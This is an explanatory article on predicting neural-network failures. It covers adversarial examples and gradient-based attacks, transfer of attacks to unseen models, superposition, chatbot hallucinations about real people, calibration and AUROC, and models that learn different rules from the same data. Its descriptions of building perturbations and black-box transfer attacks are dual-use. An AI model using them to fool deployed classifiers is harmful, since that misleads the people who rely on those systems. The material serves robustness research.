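# Predicting where neural networks fail

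## What counts as predicting a failure

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Networks label photographs, steer cars and, as large language models, answer questions. They also make mistakes, some of them on inputs that a person would find easy, and the people who build and use them seldom know beforehand which inputs will cause mistakes. Researchers try to predict these failures from a network's confidence in its answers, its internal activity, what they know about its mechanisms, and its record on earlier inputs.

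Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave what became the standard example of such a mistake. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, correctly labelled "panda" with a probability of 57.7%. They then changed every pixel value by a tiny amount, in a direction they had computed from the network itself. GoogLeNet labelled the altered picture "gibbon" with a probability of 99.3%, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists. A person sees no difference between the two pictures. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the change is too small for a standard 8-bit image file to store. An input that someone has slightly altered to make a network get it wrong is called an adversarial example. GoogLeNet was a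 strong classifier for its day, with the right label among its top five guesses 94% of the time, according to Codewords' *Neural networks are magical*.

The other error is a piece of text that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT wrote when Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a man from Trondheim in Norway, asked it "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT described a man who had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year sentence. None of this had happened, but the story gave the correct number and gender of Holmen's children and his correct home town, according to *AI hallucinations* (2025), in which the privacy organisation noyb announced a legal complaint. A plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact is called a hallucination. ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks about a person, and it no longer repeats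 the story. Systems with access to a search engine can still make such errors. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over an AI-generated summary in its search results that, by MacIsaac's account, falsely listed convictions for sexual offences. CKOM reports that a First Nation cancelled a concert because of the summary and later apologised.

### From an input to a score

A network receives its input as a list of numbers: the brightness of each pixel, or codes for the words and word fragments (tokens) of a text. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear step and passes the results on. These intermediate results are the network's activations. The last layer produces one score per possible answer, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z_j is the score of option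 j, its probability is

p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_l exp(z_l / T)

where T, the temperature, is a positive number. With T = 1, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for panda, gibbon and bear become 67%, 24% and 9%. With T = 2 the panda's share drops to 51%, although the scores and their order are the same. A language model works in this way too, except that its options are all the tokens in its vocabulary: it picks one, adds it to the text and starts again with the longer text.

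A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer, and some models also state their confidence in words. Nothing in the formula for this probability ties it to how often the answer is right. Brom and Weigang (2026) observe in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that the usual training of language models doesn't either, because learning to predict the next token does not require an answer's probability to match how often it is correct.

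Developers train a network by running it on a large set of examples, the training data, measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusting its weights to shrink the gap. They hold back other examples, the test data, to estimate how well the network will do on new inputs. The estimate is good for inputs that resemble the test data (in-distribution inputs). When the inputs in use differ from those in training or testing, there is a distribution shift, and the new inputs are out-of-distribution. Brittleness is a narrower term for failure caused by a change that should not matter to the task, such as adding a faint pattern to a photograph when the task is to tell whether it shows a panda.

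Researchers who study the inside of a network use "feature" to mean a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more of the property it represents. Features seldom line up with single neurons, the units of a layer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks, notes that one neuron often responds to several kinds of feature. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than there are dimensions to hold them.

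A probe is a small classifier that reads some fact off the activations. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built one by about the simplest recipe there is. They put thousands of questions to a language model, recorded its activations at the last token of each question, and sorted the records by whether the model went on to answer correctly. The average of each pile is a point, μ_true or μ_false, and the difference w = μ_true − μ_false is a "correctness direction". A new question with activations h then gets the score

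(h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A high score means that the question lies on the side of those the model got right. A probe of this kind can show that the activations carry information about a coming error. It leaves open whether the network makes any use of that information.

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour. To test whether the network uses the circuit, they ablate components (remove them or replace their activations with something uninformative) and check whether the behaviour changes as expected. Faithfulness is how closely a proposed circuit, or any other explanation, matches what the whole network does.

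### What to predict, and when

A model's overall error rate, the share of inputs it gets wrong, is the easiest thing to predict about it. Test data give a good estimate as long as new inputs resemble the test inputs. But the rate doesn't show which inputs the model will get wrong. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes the anticipation of AI successes and failures as a research field, illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have the same performance of 62.5%. One system's success depends on how winding the road is, another's on how foggy the weather is, and two depend on both together, while the last two show no simple pattern in either variable. A passenger about to cross a mountain in fog would need to know which system is driving, because the 62.5% average doesn't show how likely the car is to fail in those conditions.

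The passenger needs a failure region, which is a set of inputs, describable in advance, on which a model is wrong much more often than elsewhere. If the set didn't have to be describable in advance, the set of all inputs the model gets wrong would qualify, with an error rate of 100%, but it would be useless for prediction. How simple the description has to be is a matter of degree, as it is in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, which defines a system's unpredictability as the smallest average penalty that any forecaster from a fixed family can achieve when forecasting the system's successes and failures. Under this definition, a system that is unpredictable to someone limited to one variable can be quite predictable to someone who can use two.

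A model can fail on nearly all inputs of one kind while doing well on others. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits. When they shifted each pixel by a fixed amount, in the direction that the model's weights made most damaging, it misclassified 99%. Anyone who has the weights can work out how to alter the digits this way before running the model on any of them.

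The most demanding target is predicting whether a model will fail on a single input, such as one photograph or one question about a particular man. Knowing that the input belongs to a region where the model often fails is not enough. If a model is wrong about 40% of the private individuals people ask about, that failure region is worth knowing, but the model's answer about any one of them is still more likely to be right than wrong.

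A forecaster can also predict a failure before the model sees the input, using the input itself, the model's record on other inputs, and whatever is known about how the model works. The forecaster may be a person or an assessor, which is a second model trained on the first one's test results to predict whether the first will succeed on individual inputs. The researcher Nicholas Carlini had people predict how GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would perform, and *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes their predictions as only marginally better than chance.

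The model's activations are also available after it has read the input and before it answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probes on these activations. A direction learned from general trivia also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, but it did little better than guessing on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also trains probes on activations from before the answer begins, and compares them with a forecast based on the number of words in the prompt, which needs no access to the model.

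Once the model has answered, we can also examine the answer and the confidence attached to it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that judging at this point is easier but may be unsuitable, depending on the costs and the stakes. A filter can still withhold a false biography after the model has written it, but once a car has left the road, it is too late to prevent the failure.

A prospective prediction is a statement of where a model will fail, made before anyone runs the model on those inputs. By this standard, a probe reading or a confidence score is only a warning, however accurate, because the model has to process the input to produce it.

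Explaining a known error afterwards does not count as predicting it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that when a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel, the key question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure. A good explanation after the event does not answer that question, but it can lead to a prediction if someone derives from it other inputs on which the robot ought to fail and then tries them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates repairing a failure that has already appeared, detecting a faulty mechanism behind an output that looks fine, and predicting failures that nobody has yet seen. It also distinguishes a "prediction" in machine learning, which is usually just the model's output, from a prediction in the scientific sense, which applies to predicting failures and means a testable expectation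 about what will happen under stated conditions.

### Calibration and AUROC

Suppose a language model answers ten questions, gets seven right, and gives every answer a confidence of 70%. The model is perfectly calibrated on these questions, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. But the confidence score doesn't help anyone find the three errors, because it is the same for all ten answers. It lacks what *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The paper makes the same point using a constant confidence of 60%.

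The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a warning score ranks a random error above a random correct answer. Here, lower confidence means a stronger warning. Three errors and seven correct answers make 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. A pair earns 1 point if the error has the stronger warning, 0 if the correct answer does, and half a point for a tie. AUROC is the total divided by 21. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows AUROC for the same ten answers under different confidence scores.

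| Confidence attached to the ten answers | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on all ten (7 right) | Yes | 10.5 / 21 = 0.50 |
| 80% on five (4 right), 60% on five (3 right) | Yes | 13 / 21 = 0.62 |
| 99% on the seven right answers, 98% on the three wrong ones | No | 21 / 21 = 1.00 |

In the middle row, the error has the stronger warning in 8 pairs, the two answers tie in 10, and the correct answer has the stronger warning in 3, which makes 8 + 5 + 0 = 13 points. The bottom row is the reverse of the top one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly miscalibrated score can do very well on it. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark of how predictable language models' successes are, makes this point explicitly. A user who took 98% at face value would believe three false answers, but would catch all three after learning from past answers that 98% is a bad sign.

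Neither measure identifies a failure region. Suppose five of the ten questions were about capital cities and the model got them all right, while the other five were about local politicians and it got two right. If it gives 70% confidence for every answer, it is still perfectly calibrated over the ten, but it is wrong about local politicians 60% of the time. Brom and Weigang found a similar problem in Jev, a commercial model that chooses among options the user supplies. They set a confidence threshold on English data so that answers above it would be at least 95% accurate. The same threshold reached that accuracy in only 8 of 51 other language settings.

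The most ambitious proposal for predicting where a network will fail is to understand the network. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. This definition is broad enough to include a researcher who can steer a network but cannot foresee its mistakes. They are stricter about new situations, where they call accurate prediction without knowledge of the internals "arguably impossible". Lee and colleagues grade four families of interpretability methods on whether their claims are predictive, and give none of them better than a "maybe".

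It is an open question whether knowing how a network works lets anyone identify in advance the regions where it will fail. To show that it does, researchers should describe a region before running the model on it, then find a much higher error rate inside the region than outside. Their prediction should also be more accurate than one a forecaster could make from the model's past answers alone, because otherwise knowing the mechanism has added nothing.

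## Why small changes to an input can flip a network's answer

The change that turned a panda into a gibbon was too faint to see, yet it moved the network's scores a long way. Simple addition explains how this can happen. Take a scoring rule that multiplies each pixel value by a weight w_i and adds up the products. If someone changes each pixel value by an amount η_i, the score shifts by

Σ_i w_i η_i

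An attacker who can change each input value by at most ε shifts the weighted sum most by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative, so that every change increases the sum. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that with n values and weights of average magnitude m, the shift is ε · m · n.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, the average weight has size 0.01, and the attacker changes every value by 0.01, the score shifts by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 15. Under softmax, raising one option's score by 15 multiplies its odds against any other option by e^15, or about 3.3 million.

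If the changes have the same size but random signs, most of the terms cancel. The typical shift is then about ε · m · √n = 0.01 × 0.01 × 388 ≈ 0.04, which changes the odds by about 4%.

Random testing therefore misses these failures. If a tester added random noise of this size to a photograph a million times, the score would barely move. The chance that a single random pattern raises it by even 1 is below 1 in 10^144. Random noise barely helps in training either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, and it misclassified 89.4% of the digits they altered to attack it. Adding random noise during training left the error rate between 86% and 91%, depending on the kind of noise, while training on adversarial examples (adversarial training) cut it to 17.9%.

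Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear over short distances for the same sum to work. Their attack computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the network's error grows as each pixel value rises, and then moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the error. Later attacks repeat this step many times. A failed attack doesn't show that the network is safe, since a better search might succeed. Showing that no change up to a given size will flip the answer requires formal verification, a mathematical proof about the network.

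These errors fill broad regions rather than rare, scattered points. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a digit further along the harmful direction, the network stayed wrong for almost any large enough step. Random tests miss this region because the input has so many dimensions that nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the harmful one.

### Why such directions exist

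The linear argument is incomplete, because ordinary differences between pictures also add up over 150,528 values. A small change can outweigh those differences only if the score rises steeply in some direction along which natural pictures hardly vary. Researchers disagree about why training produces such directions.

One explanation is geometric. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, mapped the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They started from random noise, adjusted the pixels until the network gave the class a probability above 90%, and repeated this from many starting points. The resulting images for one class varied along more than 130,000 of the 150,528 available dimensions, while real photographs of a single class vary along only about 20.

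The images that a network labels "cat" form a region that extends in nearly every direction and so passes close to every point, including any photograph of a dog. Salvatore and colleagues modelled a simplified region in a space of 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a 32-by-32 colour image. They found that the average squared distance from a random point to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region grows from a few dimensions to all of them. They also compared 18 real networks, and those whose class regions had fewer dimensions were harder to attack. Researchers can therefore use the number of dimensions to rank networks by fragility, but it doesn't identify which pixels to change.

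Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that photographs contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that predict the class. Networks learn to use these patterns along with any others that are predictive, so an attacker can change a network's answer by altering the faint ones without visibly changing the picture.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training photograph slightly so that a trained network took it for a different class, then relabelled it with that class. Each class had a fixed wrong partner, so all the dogs might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 43.7% of them right; guessing would get 10%. When they chose the wrong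 labels at random instead, the figure was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally.

The dog pictures looked like dogs, so the new network must have learned to recognise cats from the faint patterns. Those patterns must also be present in ordinary cat photographs, or they would not have helped on the test. Because of this result, Buckner asks in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) whether answers based on them are errors at all.

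How useful the patterns are depends on how a network is trained. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, built training sets that contained only the faint patterns or only the robust, visible ones, and trained networks on each by four methods. One method used labels, and the other three learned from the pictures alone, for example by filling in hidden patches. Networks trained on the visible patterns kept at least 79% of the accuracy that ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures gave, but with the faint patterns the worst method kept only 31%. Li and colleagues concluded that the faint patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of training. Ilyas and colleagues had not claimed that the faint patterns explain every attack, and cited adversarial examples by Preetum Nakkiran that do not use them.

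### Superposition and interference

Superposition provides a possible cause inside the network. Suppose that a layer with two dimensions has to hold three features. The network can give each feature its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

v_1 = (1, 0), v_2 = (−0.5, 0.87), v_3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the features have strengths a_1, a_2 and a_3, the layer's activation is h = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + a_3 v_3. The next layer reads feature 1 by measuring how far h lies along v_1:

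v_1 · h = a_1 − 0.5 a_2 − 0.5 a_3

Raising feature 2 by 1 lowers the readout of feature 1 by 0.5, although feature 1 has not changed. This effect is called interference. It does little harm when features rarely occur together, because if only feature 1 is present, the readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the network can discard the negative ones. But if all three features are present at full strength, every readout is 0, the same as for an empty input.

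The arrangement of the directions also matters. In the triangle, raising feature 3 lowers the other two readouts equally, so it can't change which of them is larger. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives another arrangement, with v_1 = (1, 0), v_2 = (0, 1) and v_3 = (0.71, −0.71). Suppose that an input contains feature 1 at 0.50 and feature 2 at 0.55, and that the network picks the feature with the highest readout, which is correctly feature 2. Adding feature 3 at a strength of 0.10 changes the readouts of features 1 and 2 to 0.57 and 0.48. The network then picks feature 1, although feature 2 is still the strongest in the input.

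*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) argued early on that such interference could produce adversarial examples. The experiment used small networks that compress a list of features into a layer with fewer dimensions and then try to reconstruct it. When the features were rarer in the data, the networks packed in more of them. As superposition formed, vulnerability to adversarial attacks rose more than threefold, closely following the number of features per dimension. The researchers hesitated to say how far this explained adversarial examples in practice.

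In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 small networks to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions, varying how rare the features were. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for one dip where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. To test whether making networks robust reduces superposition, they trained the same kind of network on attacked inputs. The resulting networks held fewer features per dimension, and in one example pair the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

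Gorton and Lewis also studied ResNet18, a real image classifier whose true features are unknown and so can't be counted. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions at a time. The autoencoders did this more accurately for versions of ResNet18 trained to resist attacks, which suggests that those versions had less superposition. In the last stage of the ordinary version, a strong attack turned on 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as a clean image did, while a weaker, one-step attack turned on only 2% more than the clean image. They could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not test whether reducing it would make ResNet18 more robust.

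Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found evidence against a simple link between superposition and vulnerability. If superposition causes vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should reduce superposition. They estimated the number of features in use from autoencoder activations and found that such training could raise or lower it. The number as much as doubled on two-class tasks and fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in deep layers. Both this estimate and Gorton and Lewis's depend on how well the autoencoders recover the real features. Still, the results make it hard to argue that a network becomes robust simply by packing in fewer features.

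The arrangement of features may matter more than their number. Gorton and Lewis suspected this because their robust networks resisted attacks better than expected from the networks' level of superposition.

Superposition and faint predictive patterns may also be parts of the same explanation. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 that were 30 times fainter. Networks trained on attacked inputs dropped exactly the 70 faint ones, which left fewer features to pack into the same space. The clean split is not very surprising given such a large gap in strength. Elimadi also did not test it in real networks.

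### Predicting the form of an attack

In work that first appeared in 2025 as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson and colleagues asked whether the arrangement of features determines what a successful attack looks like. They began with an artificial task in which each input contains evidence for several classes and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. They could recompute the right answer after every change, and so tell a fooled network from one that had correctly responded to new evidence. The network had to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes.

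To push the answer from class j to class k, the most effective small change δ satisfies

δ ∝ W_eᵀ (w_k − w_j)

where W_e is the matrix that carries the input into the narrow layer, and w_j and w_k are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. Attacks found by ordinary search pointed almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction, and random changes scored 0). This match is weaker evidence than it looks. In a linear network like this one, the formula is just the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and it would hold without any superposition.

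Their other results are more direct evidence about the cause. When they made the layer wide enough for every class to have its own direction, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With a two-dimensional layer, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight.

They then tested vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer added just before the output. An attack meant to make the network classify a truck as a car also changes the scores for horse, ship and other classes. The overlaps between class directions in the final layer predict these side effects, and anyone with the weights can compute the overlaps without running the network. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and actual side effects on CIFAR-10.

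| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Match between predicted and actual side effects | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The predictions were good when the layer had too few dimensions to give each class its own direction, and poor when it had enough. Yet the networks with enough dimensions were almost as easy to attack. Interference in this layer influenced the attacks, but removing most of it did little to prevent them. The experiment did not vary superposition in earlier layers, where it may still have been present. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is enough to create vulnerability, but do not claim that it is necessary.

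The effect can also occur without an artificially narrow layer. Developers often penalise large weights during training, and a stronger penalty reduces the number of effective dimensions in a network's activations. When Stevinson and colleagues raised the penalty in transformers without a narrow layer, that number fell from 29 to 6 and the match rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

The overlaps are partly predictable before training. Networks that started from different random weights developed similar patterns, in which visually similar classes such as cat and dog were close together. A forecaster could therefore use the classes that interfere in an old network to estimate which will interfere in a new one. This worked less well for a stronger model, a transformer first trained on millions of other photographs. It classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and its classes were about equally far apart, in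 an order that varied from run to run. To predict which pairs of features interfere in the earlier layers, researchers would first have to identify the features.

### Which attacks carry over to other networks

An attack transfers if it was built on one network and also fools another. An attacker without access to a system's weights can therefore compute the attack on a substitute network. Each explanation of why small changes flip a network's answer can also be tested on what it predicts about transfer.

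Goodfellow and colleagues expected attacks to transfer because different networks learn similar weights from the same data. They attacked a deep network and showed the altered digits to a much simpler linear classifier. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues attributed transfer to different networks using the same faint patterns. They trained five network designs on their apparently mislabelled pictures, which carried patterns used by one particular network. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by attacks made against that network. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods.

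The superposition account makes the more specific prediction that attacks should transfer between two networks that arrange their features in the same way. Stevinson and colleagues tested this in their artificial task by changing which features tended to occur together. When features occurred independently, each network arranged them differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features occurred in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When the data imposed an order on all the features, networks arranged them in nearly the same way and 98% transferred.

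However, an altered picture can fool two networks even if they don't arrange their features the same way. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) considers two networks that give the same output for every input but represent the inputs differently inside. Any altered picture that fools one must fool the other. A change made directly to the first network's activations usually won't have the same effect on the second, because the same direction represents something different there. The paper tests this on ten ResNet18 classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Changes to the pictures carried over well, while changes to the activations mostly did not. So similar behaviour on inputs is enough for transfer, and a shared arrangement of features is one way to get it.

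How two models were trained seems a useful guide to whether an attack built on one will work on the other. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) tests attacks on models that match pictures with captions. Attacks built on one version of OpenAI's CLIP model succeeded about 84% of the time on a second version with a different internal design but similar training. They succeeded less often on ALBEF, a model that other researchers built and trained differently. The success rate there was 32% when the task was to find the caption for a picture and 50% when it was to find the picture for a caption.

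### Engineered and natural failure regions

A forecaster can therefore identify real failure regions, such as "photographs shifted by 0.01 per value in the direction of the gradient", but a camera would almost never produce an image in that region. A smudged lens or a grainy sensor is as unlikely to produce one as random noise is, as long as the disturbance has no special relation to the network's weights.

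Superposition does suggest where natural failures might occur. If two features share a direction because they seldom occur together, the network should be more likely to make an error on an ordinary photograph that contains both. To test this, researchers would list overlapping features in advance, collect unaltered photographs that contain them, and compare the network's error rate on these with its error rate on other photographs. None of the experiments above included this test.

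The closest evidence is discouraging. Stevinson and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 transformers on pictures with blur, noise and simulated weather. The network with the narrowest layer and the most interference classified 50.2% of these correctly, and the one with the widest layer classified 77.2% correctly. Both figures are about 87% of the respective network's accuracy on clean pictures, so the extra interference did not disproportionately reduce accuracy on the damaged ones.

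## Why equal test scores can hide different rules

A network can also fail on ordinary, unaltered inputs because its training examples fit more than one rule. Suppose a language model learns to turn statements into yes-or-no questions from examples such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", which becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The model could learn to move the first auxiliary verb to the front (the first-verb rule) or to move the main clause's auxiliary (the main-verb rule), which is the correct rule in English. Both rules give the same question here. But for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first-verb rule wrongly produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" If the training and test data contain no sentences like this, a model can get a perfect score with either rule, and the data are said to underdetermine the rule.

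Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models on this task from 50 random starting points. Every model scored 100% on familiar sentences. On sentences where the rules disagree, the runs that settled got either everything right or everything wrong, while others swung back and forth during training. The training data affected how likely a model was to learn each rule. Some examples only asked the model to copy a statement, and when none of these had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing", all 50 models failed to learn the main-verb rule. A forecaster who knew the training data could have predicted this failure without looking at the models.

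Researchers had seen the problem in larger models too. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of Google's language model BERT to classify whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test and shared many errors, including 526 of the 9,815 test examples that every copy got wrong. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentence pairs that swap the subject and object. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

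*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularised the term "shortcut" for a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. Some shortcuts improve test scores. For example, doctors often mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, so a network that looks for ink will score well until it is used on unmarked skin. We would expect every network trained on those pictures to have this fault. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) described a less predictable problem. Training can produce many models with equally good test scores, and which one it produces is arbitrary. The paper found that changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, could change how models for medical imaging, language and other tasks behaved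 under new conditions.

### Counting brackets or nesting them

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, asked whether researchers can tell which rule a network has learned by looking inside it while it processes familiar inputs. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to label strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training labels. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n, the rules call a string true when

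counting: o(n) = c(n)

nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j

The nesting rule therefore also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones as we read from left to right. The string `(())()` is true under both rules and `(()(((` is false under both, and the training data contained only strings on which the rules agree. They disagree about `())(()`:

| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
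|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Opening brackets so far, o(j) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Closing brackets so far, c(j) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so it is true under the counting rule. By position 3, the string has two closing brackets and only one opening bracket, so it is false under the nesting rule. Li and colleagues tested the networks on 1,000 unfamiliar strings with equal totals but bad nesting. They treated nesting as the correct rule, so a network that always counts scores 0% and one that always checks nesting scores 100%.

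The networks had one to three layers and differed in the number of attention heads per layer, the penalty on large weights, the starting weights and the order of the examples. All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the unfamiliar ones they formed three clusters. In the counting cluster, 66 networks scored exactly 0%. The nesting cluster was less exact, with only 28 networks scoring 90% or more and only three rejecting every string. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the examples, could move a network's score by more than 90 percentage points.

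The third cluster contained 18 networks that classified a string as true if it began with an opening bracket and false otherwise. They scored about 55%, because about 55% of the unfamiliar strings began with a closing bracket. This first-symbol rule would get only 75% of the familiar strings right, since half of the false ones begin with an opening bracket. The networks must therefore have used something better on familiar strings, so no accuracy test on those strings would have exposed the rule. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. Other one-layer networks seemed to use the rule for a time during training and then stop using it. All 18 networks had one layer and no penalty on large weights, and such a penalty tends to remove leftover rules.

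### Reading the rule from attention

A transformer's attention heads combine information from different positions in its input. Each head gives the positions weights that add up to 1 and mixes their information in those proportions. The bracket networks gave their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined the weights each head assigned from that marker.

A position in a string is a violation if the closing brackets up to that point outnumber the opening ones, as at position 3 of `())(()`. A head tracks violations in a string if some threshold on its attention weights separates the violations from all the other positions. In this example, weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 would qualify, and so would weights that put the violation below the threshold and everything else above it. A head is hierarchical if it tracks violations in at least 80% of the strings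 that contain both violations and other positions.

Among the familiar strings, only false ones contain violations, and a network can already reject those by counting. A head that tracks violations in the familiar strings carries information about bracket order that the counting rule doesn't need, so it is a hint that the network has learned nesting.

Hierarchical heads came in two main types. A violation-detecting head always gives more weight to violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the last bracket is a violation, and otherwise gives more weight to the other positions. Of the networks with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both.

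A hierarchical head was a good sign that a network had learned the nesting rule. One-layer networks had no such heads and never learned the rule. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings, as the rule requires. But 32% of the deeper networks that rejected more than half had no hierarchical head, so lacking one was weaker evidence that a network hadn't learned the rule. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) had already shown mathematically that a transformer can handle bracket strings well without attention patterns that reflect their structure.

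Anyone who wanted a network to check nesting could therefore identify the strings it might fail on and, before testing it on them, predict from its behaviour on other strings whether it would fail. Li and colleagues also compared the heads with other sources of information, on networks they had not used to fit the predictors. The table gives each predictor's AUROC for distinguishing nesting networks from the rest.

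| Information about the network | Tested on a random selection of networks | Tested on a new combination of depth and weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of its attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, heads per layer and weight penalty | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A forecaster who had seen other networks trained with the same settings predicted best by ignoring the internals. When the combination of settings was unfamiliar, the training details were almost useless, but the attention patterns still helped. The general statistics, such as the largest weight a head assigns, worked about as well as the hierarchical heads, even though they aren't defined in terms of violations. Using them required a set of networks with known behaviour to learn from, whereas Li and colleagues could derive the head test from the two rules.

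### A predictor that works against its rule

Li and colleagues then tested whether the heads produce the nesting behaviour they predict. They made every head give equal weight to all earlier positions, which erases any tracking of violations. Networks with violation-detecting heads became worse at nesting, as expected if those heads helped carry out the rule, while networks with sign-matching heads became better. Ablating one head at a time or replacing each head's pattern with its average had similar but weaker effects.

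So a head can be a reliable sign of a rule while interfering with it. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where red hair is associated with a different response to painkillers. A doctor could use hair color as a clue even though it doesn't cause the response. They suggest sign-matching heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or components that malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

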